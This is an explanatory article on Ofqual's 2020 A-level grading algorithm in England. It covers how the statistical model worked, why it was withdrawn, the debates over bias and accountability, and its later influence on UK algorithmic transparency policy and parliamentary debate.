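# The Legacy of Ofqual's 2020 Grading Algorithm in UK Debate on Algorithmic Accountability

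## What did Ofqual's algorithm do in 2020, and why was it withdrawn?

The Ofqual grading algorithm was a statistical model that England's exams regulator used in August 2020 to award A-level grades to students who had sat no exams. Students in England usually take A levels at 18, and universities rely on the results for admissions. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the Covid-19 pandemic, so the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation (Ofqual), which is independent of ministers, had to find another way to grade about 275,000 people. Its model lowered nearly 40% of the grades that schools and colleges had submitted. Students protested, lawyers prepared challenges, and four days after results day the government and Ofqual switched to teachers' grades.

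The episode has since become a standard British example in arguments about algorithmic accountability, meaning the duty of those who commission, build and use an algorithm to explain, answer for and correct its decisions.

### The direction to hold grades steady

Neither the Department for Education nor Ofqual had a plan for the cancellation of an entire exam series, according to *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025), which the department submitted to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Ministers announced the cancellation on 18 March 2020. By the next day, officials had outlined to Downing Street a way to award grades without exams. Teachers would estimate each student's grade and rank the students, and the exam boards would then adjust the estimates statistically.

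On 31 March, the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, formally directed Ofqual to standardise the grades, adjusting them so that they meant the same across schools and years. In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) told Ofqual's chief regulator to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual is legally obliged to have regard to such a direction, but it had to work out the method itself. It opened a consultation on the principles on 15 April (Ofqual, 2020). Williamson also wanted appeals limited to whether the process had used the right data and applied it correctly, without reopening teachers' judgement of a student's ability.

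Standardisation was meant to correct for teachers' predictions, which tend to be optimistic. If every student had received the teachers' grade, the share of A-level grades at A* would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, according to the figures in Ofqual's technical report on the model, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Some schools were also more generous than others, so without some correction, students at more cautious schools would have lost out. Oldroyd quotes a July 2020 Ofqual analysis which found that some centres with ordinary past results had submitted only A* and A grades.

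In March 2020, officials already thought it "likely that some students will be unfairly disadvantaged by" the correction, according to a planning paper that Ofqual (2025) quotes in evidence to the same inquiry. They also expected difficulty defending grades that seemed to be based on earlier scores and other students' results.

### From rank order to grade

Each school or college (a "centre") sent the exam boards a grade and a rank for every student in every subject. The grade, called the centre assessed grade, was the one the centre judged the student most likely to have achieved had the exams taken place. The rank was the student's position among everyone the centre had entered for that subject. Ofqual wanted the ranks because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting exact grades.

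For A levels, the main procedure in Ofqual's technical report then ran as follows:

1. The exam boards took the centre's results in the subject over the previous three years and worked out what share of its students had reached each grade or better.
2. They compared this year's students with those earlier ones on prior attainment, meaning average results at GCSE, the exams that students take at 16. A national table showed how students in each of ten GCSE bands had gone on to perform in the subject. Applying it to both groups gave two predictions, and the gap between them indicated how much stronger or weaker the new group was.
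3. They moved the centre's past pattern of grades up or down by that gap. Where many students lacked GCSE records, they moved it less.
4. They laid the teachers' rank order over the adjusted pattern and handed out grades from the top.
5. They spread the students along an artificial mark scale and set national cut-off points, so that results in each subject came close to a national prediction. This could move students near a boundary up or down a grade.

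Steps 1 to 3 reduce to one formula, P = c + r(q − p). P is the calculated share of current students at a given grade or above, and c is the same share for the centre's past students. The national table predicts shares of p for the past group and q for the current one, and r is the lower of the two groups' proportions of students with usable GCSE records. Ofqual illustrates the formula with a centre that has 35 entrants and a past A* rate of 6.7%. The table predicts 5.2% for its past students and 6.5% for its current ones, and r is 0.89, so the A* rate rises to 7.9%, or three students. The student ranked 35th gets a U (ungraded) before any national adjustment, because the calculated distribution puts about 3% of the group below the lowest pass grade.

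An invented example, which leaves out the prior-attainment adjustment and the national cut-offs, shows the effect on individuals. A school enters 20 students for a subject in which its past results were 10% A*, 20% A, 40% B and 30% C.

| Grade | Share of past results | Number of students | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 10% | 2 | 1–2 |
| A | 20% | 4 | 3–6 |
| B | 40% | 8 | 7–14 |
| C | 30% | 6 | 15–20 |

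Suppose teachers had given the top five students an A*, but the model allowed only two. The students ranked third, fourth and fifth would drop to an A. Their essays, mock exams and coursework affected their grades only through their rank. A student's GCSE results affected the school's overall spread of grades but did not determine that student's own grade. An unusually good year group could therefore raise its grades only as far as its GCSE results supported. Jones and Safak (2020) wrote that the model disproportionately disadvantaged strong groups at historically weak schools in *Can algorithms ever make the grade?*, an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research institute that studies the social effects of data and AI.

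The 2020 model often comes up in debates about AI, but it was a fixed statistical procedure, not machine learning. A machine-learning system fits its own rule to training examples, and its developers may struggle to say what the rule is. For the 2020 model, people wrote the formulas and chose the thresholds beforehand, and the percentages came from past results. A patient person with the inputs could have checked a school's grades on a spreadsheet. Jones and Safak did not think the system was especially advanced or new.

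### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

Ofqual thought it indefensible to standardise very small groups statistically, since a past pattern based on a handful of students is unreliable. It measured the size of an entry by the harmonic mean (an average that leans towards the smaller number) of the current entrants and the students in the historical data. If the result was below 5, students received their centre assessed grades. Between 5 and 15, the boards blended the teachers' pattern of grades with the model's, and the weight given to the teachers' pattern fell steadily from 100% to zero as the entry size increased. Above 15, the boards used only the model's pattern, apart from separate arrangements for very large entries.

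Another invented school enters eight students every year. It has 8 current students and 24 past ones, which gives a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades carry 30% of the weight. If the school in the table had entered 20 students every year, its harmonic mean would be 30 and its teachers' grades would carry no weight.

Because teachers' grades were high, subjects with small classes did well. In German, about 70% of centres fell under the lower threshold, and the share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points from 2019. In psychology, where the model alone determined the pattern of grades at 71% of centres, the share rose by 0.5 points. Ofqual had considered offsetting the high grades by grading larger centres more severely, but decided that this would be unfair to their students.

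Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and Jones and Safak concluded that the rule gave private school pupils better grades. The results are consistent with this: the share of A-level grades at A or above rose from 43.9% to 48.6% at independent schools, but only from 20.5% to 20.8% at sixth-form and further education colleges. These raw figures cannot isolate the effect of class size, because the mix of students at each type of centre may also have changed between years. People disagreed about whether this pattern made the model biased, and Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reported similar levels of adjustment across socio-economic groups.

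### What the accuracy test measured

Because there were no 2020 exam results to check a model against, Ofqual and the exam boards tested the candidate models on earlier data. They used each one to predict 2019 grades and counted how often the prediction matched the grade a student had achieved. For the chosen model, Jones and Safak give an average accuracy of about 60% across A-level subjects. When Ofqual excluded centres with fewer than 10 entrants, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of the 55 subjects tested.

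Ofqual defended these figures by comparing them with ordinary marking, where the chance that a student gets the grade a senior examiner would have given falls in a broadly similar range. The comparison is fair on the size of the error, but the two kinds of error are hard to equate, because someone else can review a script that an examiner misjudged, and there was no script to review when the model got a grade wrong.

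The test was also easier than real use. Ofqual had no teacher rankings for the 2019 students, so it ranked them by their actual exam marks. The 60% therefore shows how well the model could recover grades from a perfect rank order. Accuracy in 2020 may well have been lower, because teachers had to rank students without any exam. However, Ofqual also ran the test without the small-class rule, and thought this made some of the figures pessimistic.

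The education magazine Tes reports that Sir Jon Coles, a senior figure in education, told the Covid-19 Inquiry he had warned Williamson that the grades could not be modelled accurately and that hundreds of thousands of young people would suffer serious unfairness. Coles said Williamson replied that Coles might be right but it was too late. Williamson told the inquiry he did not recall saying this, though he accepted there had been too much "groupthink" about standardisation.

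### Results day and the reversal

Students received their A-level results on 13 August 2020. The model's output, which Ofqual called calculated grades, matched the centre assessed grades in 58.7% of cases, was lower in 39.1% and was higher in 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but about 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Nationally, 27.6% of grades were at A or above, up from 25.2% the year before. The model had therefore more or less met Williamson's direction, but some students had missed university offers because of how earlier pupils at their school had performed.

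Jones and Safak describe how the appeals system broke down within days. On the eve of results, Williamson announced that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published its criteria for a valid mock two days after results day and withdrew them the same evening. Meanwhile, universities were filling their places based on the calculated grades, so even a successful appeal might come too late. Students could otherwise sit an exam in the autumn or the following summer, but for many this would mean a year's delay.

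Hundreds of students protested, and the campaign group Foxglove backed a London student, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, in a planned judicial review. They argued that Ofqual had exceeded its statutory powers, because the model graded schools on their history when the regulator's task was to secure grades that reflected what each student knew and could do. They also argued that the process broke data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions about people. According to Jones and Safak, Ofqual maintained that it had profiled centres rather than individuals, and that humans reviewed the process. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, accepted this reading, though some experts rejected it. The government and Ofqual gave way before any court ruled on the question.

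The government made its U-turn on 17 August. Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests* describes officials and advisers near Williamson's office gathered around a flip chart with a question written on it about what they would do about a U-turn, after the government had spent days resisting one over what became known as the "mutant algorithm". Students now received the higher of their centre assessed grade and their calculated grade, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. The same rule applied to GCSEs, whose results came out on 20 August, so the model never lowered the grades GCSE students received.

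Withdrawing the algorithm led to the grade inflation that the government's direction to Ofqual was meant to prevent. In *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP*, Stacey (2020), then Ofqual's acting chief regulator, put the overall rise in A and A* grades at A level at 13 percentage points.

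## What lessons did reviewers and research institutes draw from it?

The Ada Lovelace Institute published an analysis by Jones and Safak on 18 August 2020, the day after the U-turn. They accepted that a standardisation algorithm could in principle have worked, and that there were no good options once exams were cancelled. They objected mainly to the goal, which put stable national standards ahead of fair results for individuals. They saw this as a political choice that needed democratic debate before Ofqual acted on it. Jo-Anne Baird, an adviser to Ofqual, had said publicly that the algorithm was the best possible under the government's direction.

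Jones and Safak also complained that the public had to wait until results day to learn the goal. This is too strong, because Ofqual had already told people in its April consultation that schools' past results would count. But outsiders could not see how heavily those results would count or how the model would affect individual grades.

### Scrutiny before use

Ofqual published the exact model only with the results, apparently so that teachers would not grade with it in mind. The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, worried that Ofqual's technical advisory group consisted mainly of government employees and current or former staff of the regulators. The society offered independent experts, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a five-year non-disclosure agreement. Jones and Safak concluded that independent experts must be able to review any system that depends on public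 trust. They also thought schools should have been able to appeal in the weeks before results day, while university places were still open.

They also wanted a clearer role for data protection regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office had accepted Ofqual's account, but Norway's regulator was stricter with the International Baccalaureate, a school qualification whose organisers had also used schools' past results to calculate grades. It called this profiling and gave notice that it intended to order corrections.

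In Civil Service World's *Five data-ethics and AI experts on... what we can learn* (2020), Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that the algorithm had done "immeasurable harm to trust" in public bodies' use of such systems. Kind made this judgement within days, before anyone had measured the effect. Kind's proposed remedies included published evidence of accuracy and independent review. Cori Crider of Foxglove, the group behind the planned judicial review, doubted that better procedure would be enough. Crider argued that safeguards can reduce bias, but that focusing on them can obscure whether people accept the use of an algorithm for that decision at all. Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute suggested that teachers could have standardised grades among themselves, though this would have been hard to organise across every school during a lockdown.

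The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) pointed out that the model was fairly simple, fairly open and designed in good faith, yet neither 12,000 consultation responses nor a parliamentary committee had prevented the harm. It asked what this implied for more secretive systems, especially those affecting people less visible than school leavers.

### Was the model biased?

The argument about bias centred on private schools. FFT Education Datalab (2020), a school data research group, estimated from 2019 entries that about a tenth of A-level entries at private schools were in subjects with five or fewer students, a larger share than at other types of centre. About two-fifths were in subjects with 15 or fewer, although one group of state schools matched that figure. These estimates support Jones and Safak's view that the small-class rule favoured private schools.

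A reader of the Datalab's post objected that the gains were proportional. Schools Week's *A level results 2020 private schools see biggest boost in top grades* (2020) reported that the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by only 2 points at comprehensives, from 19.8% to 21.8%. But the starting share at independent schools was more than twice as high, so both shares had grown by about a tenth. The arithmetic is right, but it does not explain the results at colleges, where the share started close to that of comprehensives and grew by only about 1.5%. Colleges tend to enter large groups, so the small-class rule fits this pattern better, although the Datalab acknowledged that changes in students' prior attainment or choice of subjects could also have contributed.

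Critics also objected to the use of schools' past results. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophy paper named after the protesters' chant, argues that the bias came from the model rather than the data. The exam records were complete and arguably less biased than teachers' grades, and Stinson thinks it reasonable to adjust for how a school tends to predict grades. The unfairness came from tying individual grades so closely to the school's record that a student's own work could not overcome it. Stinson also thinks the designers probably did not consider that a talented student might attend a historically weak school. The March 2020 planning paper is evidence against this, since officials already expected some students to lose out unfairly.

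Ofqual's deputy chief regulator, Michelle Meadows, rejected the charge, saying in Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) that "there has been no bias in the model this year." *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (Lee, Stringer and Zanini, 2020) set out Ofqual's evidence. It compared the gaps between groups of students in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019, by gender, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, eligibility for free school meals and socio-economic status. It then repeated the comparison with statistical models that separated the effect of each characteristic from the others and from prior attainment. It found that the calculated grades had neither created new gaps nor widened old ones, and that they stayed closer to the established pattern than teachers' grades did.

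Both sides can be right because they measured different things. Ofqual's list of characteristics did not include school type, so its analysis could pick up an advantage for private schools only indirectly. Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020) found no analysis of this advantage in Ofqual's results-day technical report. Group averages also hide errors that cancel out. If the model gives grades that are too low to a strong year group at one poor school, and grades that are too high to a weak year group at another, the average for poor students may not change.

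The model also tended to preserve existing gaps, because it based each school's 2020 results on its earlier ones. Suppose two schools each enter 100 students, and 40 at the first and 10 at the second usually get an A. In 2020, 40 and 16 would have earned one in an exam, narrowing the gap from 30 percentage points to 24. If the model repeats the old pattern, six students at the second school lose an A, but an equality check would not detect a problem because the gap is still 30 points. The real model would have allowed for some of this improvement if the students' GCSE results reflected it. The report *A Level and University Access 2021* (2021) called this preservation of gaps "enforced maintenance".

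Whether standardisation disadvantaged poorer students also depends on the baseline. It cut the share of entries at C or above by 10 percentage points for the poorest students and by 8 for the richest, according to Ofqual figures reported by Tes. Poorer students therefore lost slightly more than richer students relative to their teachers' grades, but not relative to earlier years. Neither baseline shows what they would have achieved in an exam.

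Teachers' judgements had biases of their own. The Education Policy Institute warned in *A level results 2020 analysis* (2020) that these biases could also distort the rankings on which the model relied. In *Pupils with graduate parents received an unfair advantage in their A-level results*, a post for the LSE, Anders, Macmillan and colleagues (2021) reported on a survey that included about 300 students affected by the A-level cancellations. Those with graduate parents were 17 percentage points more likely to say that their teachers' grades were higher than their calculated ones, though the sample is small and the data are self-reported. Research described in the University of Cambridge's *Pandemic grade inflation strengthened university prospects* found that teachers' grades increased the advantages of private school pupils but also got some disadvantaged students onto highly selective courses.

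### Roger Taylor's defence and a reply

Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual until December 2020, also thought teachers' grades were more biased than the algorithm's. In June 2021 he published an essay, *Is the algorithm working for us?*, with the Centre for Progressive Policy, a think tank. The Independent quotes him as writing, "The mistakes were made by humans, not machines." According to the think tank's press release, *Ex head of Ofqual argues failure to learn lessons of 2020 algorithm* (2021), Taylor believed that the model was unbiased and did what Ofqual designed it to do, but that the task itself was unfair.

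In Schools Week's interview *Roger Taylor* (2021), Taylor said that finding a model that was accurate, prevented grade inflation and satisfied the public was "an unsolvable problem". He said the government had taken away students' chance to prove themselves, and any moderation would fail some students who would have passed their exams. People would not let a prediction decide their future, even if the model was the fairest method when judged by overall outcomes. He thought the government should have accepted higher grades and offered more university places. But Schools Week noted that by the following summer, schools were warning that some students with top grades had no offers because universities had admitted too many people the year before.

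Explaining why Ofqual did not stop, Taylor said it was possible to work out earlier that the plan would fail, but that a regulator that dropped the model would risk taking a political decision. He also pointed to the April consultation, in which 54% of respondents agreed with Ofqual on how much weight to give schools' past results and 33% disagreed. At an event reported in Schools Week's *Ex Ofqual chair gross miscalculation caused 2020 exams fiasco* (2021), he said Ofqual had known that "in many cases people would be given the wrong grade".

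In *An A\*, in Reputation Management?*, a reply for the Higher Education Policy Institute, Sherwood (2021) accused Taylor of shifting the blame to ministers. Taylor had written that Ofqual recommended either socially distanced exams or leaving certificates that would not count as A levels, and that the government rejected both. Sherwood checked this against an Ofqual paper on 11 options, dated 16 March 2020, two days before the cancellation. Ofqual preferred to hold exams as usual, but its shortlist of three also included teachers' estimates with statistical moderation, which is roughly what happened. The leaving certificate was last on the list of eight options Ofqual had dropped.

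The paper shows that Ofqual considered moderation a serious option before Williamson directed it to standardise grades. This weakens the idea that ministers simply imposed the method, although Williamson's direction still set the goal. It does not show what Ofqual advised after 16 March.

Sherwood also dismissed Taylor's claim that the plan had broad support, because people had not known what they were supporting. Ofqual had shown some information about the model at an event on 21 July. Huy Duong, a critic of the process, used a single slide to estimate that nearly 40% of A-level grades would fall, and The Guardian reported the figure six days before results day.

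### Public confidence across the four nations

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees official statistics in the UK, took a broader view in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021). Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had also cancelled exams, calculated grades with statistical models and then gone back to the grades schools had submitted. The OSR met all four regulators and read published documents. It examined the whole process, from ministers' directions to the planned appeals, against its code of practice, which covers trustworthiness, quality and value. It did not set out to judge how well any regulator had performed.

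The OSR found it striking that all four models had failed to win public confidence, despite their differences. It concluded that confidence depends as much on openness, communication and public acceptability as on technical design. However, all four models used schools' past results for at least some grades, so the comparison cannot show whether people would have rejected any statistical model or only one that used those results.

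The OSR also criticised the regulators for not fully explaining how uncertain the results were, and noted that statisticians had reached only limited agreement on the methods. Few people had checked individual results before release, even though the OSR thought it predictable that large differences from teachers' grades would cause concern. Taylor's essay, as Sherwood quotes it, attributes the limited checking to legal advice that the courts would quite likely reject the whole approach if Ofqual changed grades before releasing them.

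The OSR gave public bodies three principles:

- **Be open and trustworthy.** Explain the model's aims and limitations, and act on feedback.
- **Be rigorous and ensure quality throughout.** Involve a full range of experts, and check both the data and the results.
- **Meet the need and provide public value.** Consider whether a model is the right approach at all, and test whether the people affected find it acceptable.

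It also recommended clear and distinct roles for a model's commissioner, typically a minister, and its developer, typically a team of officials. Commissioners should understand the model's assumptions and say whether they are acceptable. In 2020, this would have required Ofqual to explain how keeping national grades steady would affect strong students at weak schools, and Williamson to decide whether to accept that effect.

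The OSR feared that public bodies would avoid useful models. It cited Williamson, who said in January 2021 that for that summer's grades "we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". One minister's remark about exams is weak evidence of how the rest of the public sector would act.

### The CDEI review and Taylor's second post

While he chaired Ofqual, Taylor also chaired the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's advisory body on data and AI. His official biography, *Roger Taylor*, dates that appointment to July 2018. In the Budget that October, the Chancellor announced that the CDEI would investigate bias in algorithmic decisions. The CDEI's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) came out on 27 November. It studied recruitment, financial services, policing and local government, and the CDEI had done most of the work before the exams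 controversy.

The CDEI's board wrote in the preface to its review that the issue had "exploded into mainstream attention in the context of exam results". The review called for a compulsory transparency duty on every public body whose algorithms strongly affect important decisions about individuals. Each organisation would have to publish how it decided to use the algorithm, what type of algorithm it was, how the algorithm fitted into the wider decision and what the organisation had done to treat people fairly.

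The exams may not have prompted this recommendation, since a parliamentary committee and the Law Society had already called for public registers of algorithms. The review also did not focus directly on the unfairness of ignoring individual circumstances, which was central to the students' complaint. The exams most clearly influenced how the board presented its case. It wrote that the summer's events had made the public more nervous about algorithms, and that openness was the best response.

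Taylor's dual role at Ofqual and the CDEI drew criticism as soon as the grades came out. Byline Times' *Exams Watchdog Boss Flouted Concerns on Algorithm Bias* (2020) accused him of ignoring the CDEI's 2019 interim report, which warned that algorithms can reinforce biases in their data. Steerpike made the same point in The Spectator's *Ofqual boss's algorithm malfunction*. The Institute for the Future of Work cited the dual role as an example of "obvious obstacles or conflicts" within government.

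According to a footnote in the CDEI's review, Taylor recused himself from any changes to the final version after the August controversy, and the CDEI had no direct role in assessing Ofqual's approach. The recusal did not cover the earlier work.

The head of the Institute for the Future of Work, one of the review's three independent advisers, responded to it in *Accountability for algorithms* (2020), a guest post for the Ada Lovelace Institute. The post cited the grading "farrago" as a sign of public frustration over harm and accountability. It welcomed the transparency duty but argued that voluntary guidance had failed, and called for an Accountability for Algorithms Act that would also cover private companies.

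### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

In its review, the CDEI offered to help the Government Digital Service design and pilot a transparency scheme. According to IAPP's *UK CDDO, CDEI create Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, it later developed the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard with the Central Digital and Data Office, another government digital team. The government published the standard in November 2021. Public bodies use its template to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool, and the records go into a public repository. The standard very likely grew out of the review's recommendation, since the CDEI worked on both.

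Few organisations used the standard at first. Public bodies had published 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them in the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The increase followed the government's announcement in February 2024 that the standard would become a requirement for central departments. The government set out the scope and exemptions in December 2024. In February 2025 it added compliance to the controls on departments' digital spending, as PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported.

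The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March that year. These records did not cover the public bodies that departments oversee. In February 2026, the minister Ian Murray was still describing a "phased mandatory rollout" in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

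The requirement is narrower than the one the CDEI proposed. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, it applies to central departments and some of the bodies they oversee, while the standard is only recommended for the rest of the public sector. Councils and police forces are therefore not bound by it, although local government and policing were two of the four sectors the CDEI studied.

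Official accounts of the standard tend to justify it in general terms. The Government Digital Service's page, which covers its progress to March 2026, does not mention the exams. Data in Government uses eligibility for government programmes or benefits as its example of a high-impact decision.

*Designing transparency for government AI* (2026), a post on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 125 published records and lists the exams first among cases that show the need for a transparency standard. A disclaimer says the opinions are the authors' own. The post says the algorithm was "found to unfairly benefit private school students", but neither Ofqual nor the OSR made that finding, and FFT Education Datalab offered it only as a working hypothesis. The post also argues that earlier openness could have reduced the harm in cases like this. Duong's estimate from a single slide supports that argument,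 though openness would have helped only if ministers had been willing to change the goal.

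## How has the episode figured in Parliament and public opinion?

On 2 September 2020, about two weeks after the U-turn, the House of Commons Education Committee questioned four of Ofqual's leaders. Robert Halfon, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, summed up the regulator's written statement as "Not me, guv".

### Who took the blame

In the Education Committee transcript *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020), Roger Taylor said that Williamson had decided to cancel exams and use calculated grades, without consulting Ofqual further after its initial advice, and that Ofqual had then designed the model. Halfon asked whether the decisions about the algorithm were entirely Ofqual's. Taylor said they were, although he also described "continuous collaboration" with the Department for Education and the exam boards.

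Taylor explained that Ofqual can refuse a minister's direction that contradicts its legal duties to ensure that grades are valid, maintain standards from year to year and command public confidence. In a written statement published that day, he acknowledged that Ofqual could have rejected Williamson's direction but had decided that calculated grades were in students' interests (Ofqual, 2020). He told the committee that a regulator should not ignore a minister because it doubts that the public will ever trust the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with his account of Ofqual's duties, since a direction that contradicts the duty to command public confidence is one it can refuse.

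Ministers had also heard about the risks. Julie Swan, Ofqual's director for general qualifications, said Ofqual had advised on 16 March that moderating teachers' estimates fairly would be "challenging, if not impossible". A paper for a ministerial group on 1 May warned of widespread dissatisfaction, and a briefing for Downing Street on 7 August covered students whose results would be out of line with their school's record.

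The hearing also clarified what had happened over mock exams. Taylor said Ofqual had advised Williamson that it might not be able to run appeals based on mock results within its legal duties, but Williamson announced the policy anyway. Ofqual agreed its criteria with the department and Williamson's office, and published them at about 3pm on Saturday 15 August. That evening, Williamson phoned Taylor and asked the board to reconsider. The board met at around 10pm, concluded that events were getting out of control, and took the criteria down. By Sunday evening Ofqual had decided that only the centre assessed grades would work, and Taylor said Williamson had come to accept this. Halfon thought that removing the criteria at a minister's request called Ofqual's independence into question, but Taylor insisted that Ofqual had acted independently.

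A week later, MPs debated a motion to release ministers' papers on the grading. Hansard's *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020) records one speaker citing Taylor's evidence to ask whether Williamson had decided alone to cancel the exams. Williamson had told the House on 1 September that people had believed Ofqual's system to be "fair and robust".

### Did the approach work as intended?

Taylor wrote in his statement that the approach had lost public confidence while "operating exactly as we had intended it to". In an example he gave the committee, 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss that grade in the exam. Without exams, the model still had to give about 200 of them a B, and teachers' rankings and past results determined which ones. Each of those students could reasonably say they were an A-grade student, since they had not sat an exam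 that showed otherwise.

The example explains the students' anger, but the claim that everything worked as intended is true only of the statistics. The policy also relied on autumn exams, which were meant to let disappointed students prove themselves and start university in January. Taylor accepted that long school closures and the lack of arrangements for late entry had removed this option for many.

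Some MPs thought the model itself was defective. Christian Wakeford described a college where over 70% of students had been downgraded, and said some straight-A students had received Ds or Us. Ofqual replied that only about 0.2% of results looked anomalous. The college's figure included every student whose result was lower than the teachers' grade, even if that grade had been too generous. Ofqual's figure covered only cases its checks could detect, such as one student whose teachers' grade was far above the rest of the group's at a school that had not inflated its grades. Neither figure measures how many grades were wrong. Taylor roughly estimated that about a third of students probably received a grade one above or one below what they would have got in the exam, and nobody could tell which students they were.

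Taylor said it was "exactly the wrong conclusion" that a better algorithm would have made the results fair. He pointed to Scotland, where the model gave teachers' grades more weight and the public still rejected it, but that is evidence against only one alternative. Halfon passed on a question from Sir Jon Coles about what analysis Ofqual had done of high achievers at weaker schools. Michelle Meadows said Ofqual had looked at this group but had not published the work.

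Taylor conceded more about private schools than Ofqual's equality analysis had. He said Ofqual knew that leaving small classes unstandardised would favour these schools but could not find a solution. He added that standardisation still reduced their advantage, meaning compared with giving everyone their teachers' grades.

### "Mutant algorithm"

On 26 August, a week before the hearing, Prime Minister Boris Johnson gave the episode its nickname when he told pupils at a Leicestershire school that their grades "were almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", as reported in Tes' *PM blames grading crisis on 'mutant algorithm'* (2020). Kevin Courtney of the National Education Union called the comments "brazen", according to PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames 'mutant algorithm' for exams debacle* (2020).

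The model was a fixed procedure that did roughly what Williamson had directed, although the phrase suggests that it had changed by itself into something nobody had planned. When the Labour MP Ian Mearns asked at the hearing when the algorithm had mutated, Meadows replied, "I don't believe that the algorithm ever mutated."

Within two weeks, one of Johnson's own MPs had used the phrase to criticise another government policy. In August, ministers had proposed changing the "standard method", the formula for estimating how many homes each English council area needs. Hansard (2020) records a debate on the subject on 7 September, led by Andrew Griffith, the Conservative MP for Arundel and South Downs. He told the Commons that, perhaps not for the first time that summer, ministers' good intentions had been "sabotaged by a 'mutant algorithm' cooked up in the wet market of Whitehall", as quoted by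 Hailstone in *Conservative MP denounces 'mutant' planning algorithm*.

One of Griffith's objections closely resembled the students' complaint. He said the formula treated past performance as a predictor of the future, so districts that had built a lot of homes would have to keep doing so. He also said it ignored floodplains, protected landscapes and other land where nobody could build. Horsham council, whose district is partly in his constituency, said its minimum target would rise from 920 homes a year to 1,715.

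Government insiders disputed that the housing formula was an algorithm, according to PoliticsHome's *Why is the new housing algorithm facing backlash from Conservative MPs?*. It was one in the broad sense of a set of rules for turning inputs into a number, but so are most funding and tax formulas. By then the word had itself become a criticism, and the Conservative leader of Wokingham council warned of "yet another algorithm shambles".

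On 8 October, the Conservative backbencher Bob Seely moved that the government delay the housing formula until MPs had debated and voted on it. Theresa May, the former prime minister, spoke in support. "I would have thought that the Government might have abandoned algorithms by now," she said, according to Hansard's *Planning and House Building* (2020). The law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Politicians in Revolt* (2020) reported that the motion passed.

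The ministry then replaced its proposed revision with another algorithm. On 16 December, the Housing Secretary, Robert Jenrick, announced the change in *Plan to regenerate England's cities with new homes* (2020). The new method raised the figures for the 20 largest cities by 35%, according to Housing Today's *Government reversal on housing algorithm piles 35% uplift on numbers*.

The exam grading episode gave the Conservative rebels a memorable phrase, but they had strong reasons to oppose the planning proposal and would probably have done so even if grading had gone smoothly. The proposal would have moved housebuilding towards Conservative areas in the shires and suburbs, and Seely expected voters to punish the party at the next local elections. PoliticsHome cited reports that up to 70 Conservative MPs were unhappy with parts of the planning reforms.

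### Williamson's promise

The episode had a much more direct effect on the next year's grades. On 6 January 2021, with schools closed to most pupils again, Williamson told MPs that summer exams would not go ahead. He also promised to trust teachers rather than algorithms (Hansard, *Covid-19*, 2021), a promise the OSR later cited. Teachers would assess the grades, with training and support to keep grading consistent. Whittaker (2021) reported in *Teacher assessment grades to replace GCSE and A level exams in 2021* that no algorithm would adjust the grades.

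When Halfon asked in September what would happen if exams could not take place in 2021, Taylor said Ofqual's "strong view" was not to fall back on centre assessed grades. He thought evidence gathered in such different circumstances could not support a fair comparison between students, and suggested extra exam papers or online tests instead. Taylor had left Ofqual by the time Williamson decided otherwise.

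In July 2021, Jo Saxton, the government's preferred candidate for chief regulator, echoed Williamson's slogan when she told the Education Committee that it "should be teachers rather than algorithms making the decision". Her evidence, in the committee's *Appointment of the Chief Regulator of Ofqual* (2021), also describes what had replaced the model. Exam boards reviewed every school's grading policy, spoke to every school and collected samples of evidence. They also visited schools whose data caused concern, but statistics no longer set anyone's grade.

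Halfon worried that this would build grade inflation into the system. Saxton answered that only teachers knew what their students had been able to study during the pandemic. She also called national exams "absolutely the most reliable way to go" once students were back in school. She therefore objected to calculating grades in place of exams, and was defending an emergency arrangement for one summer. Neither she nor Williamson was setting out a rule for algorithms elsewhere in government.

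### Questions in the Lords

Members of the House of Lords were quicker to treat the episode as a lesson about AI. On 9 September 2020, one peer said the "A-level algorithm fiasco" had "hugely damaged" trust in the government's use of AI, and asked whether it was now crucial to put the CDEI on a statutory footing (Hansard, 2020). The minister, Baroness Barran, agreed that trust was vital and pointed to the government's new National Data Strategy. The Lords Liaison Committee urged the same change in a report on AI policy that December, as Lord Clement-Jones later recalled (Hansard, 2022), but the CDEI never became a statutory body.

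Two weeks after that exchange, Baroness Garden asked what the government had made of outside expert advice before Ofqual used the algorithm. Baroness Berridge, the education minister, began her answer with Ofqual's independence and its responsibility for standards (Hansard, 2020). This was the government's account of the same division of labour that Taylor had described.

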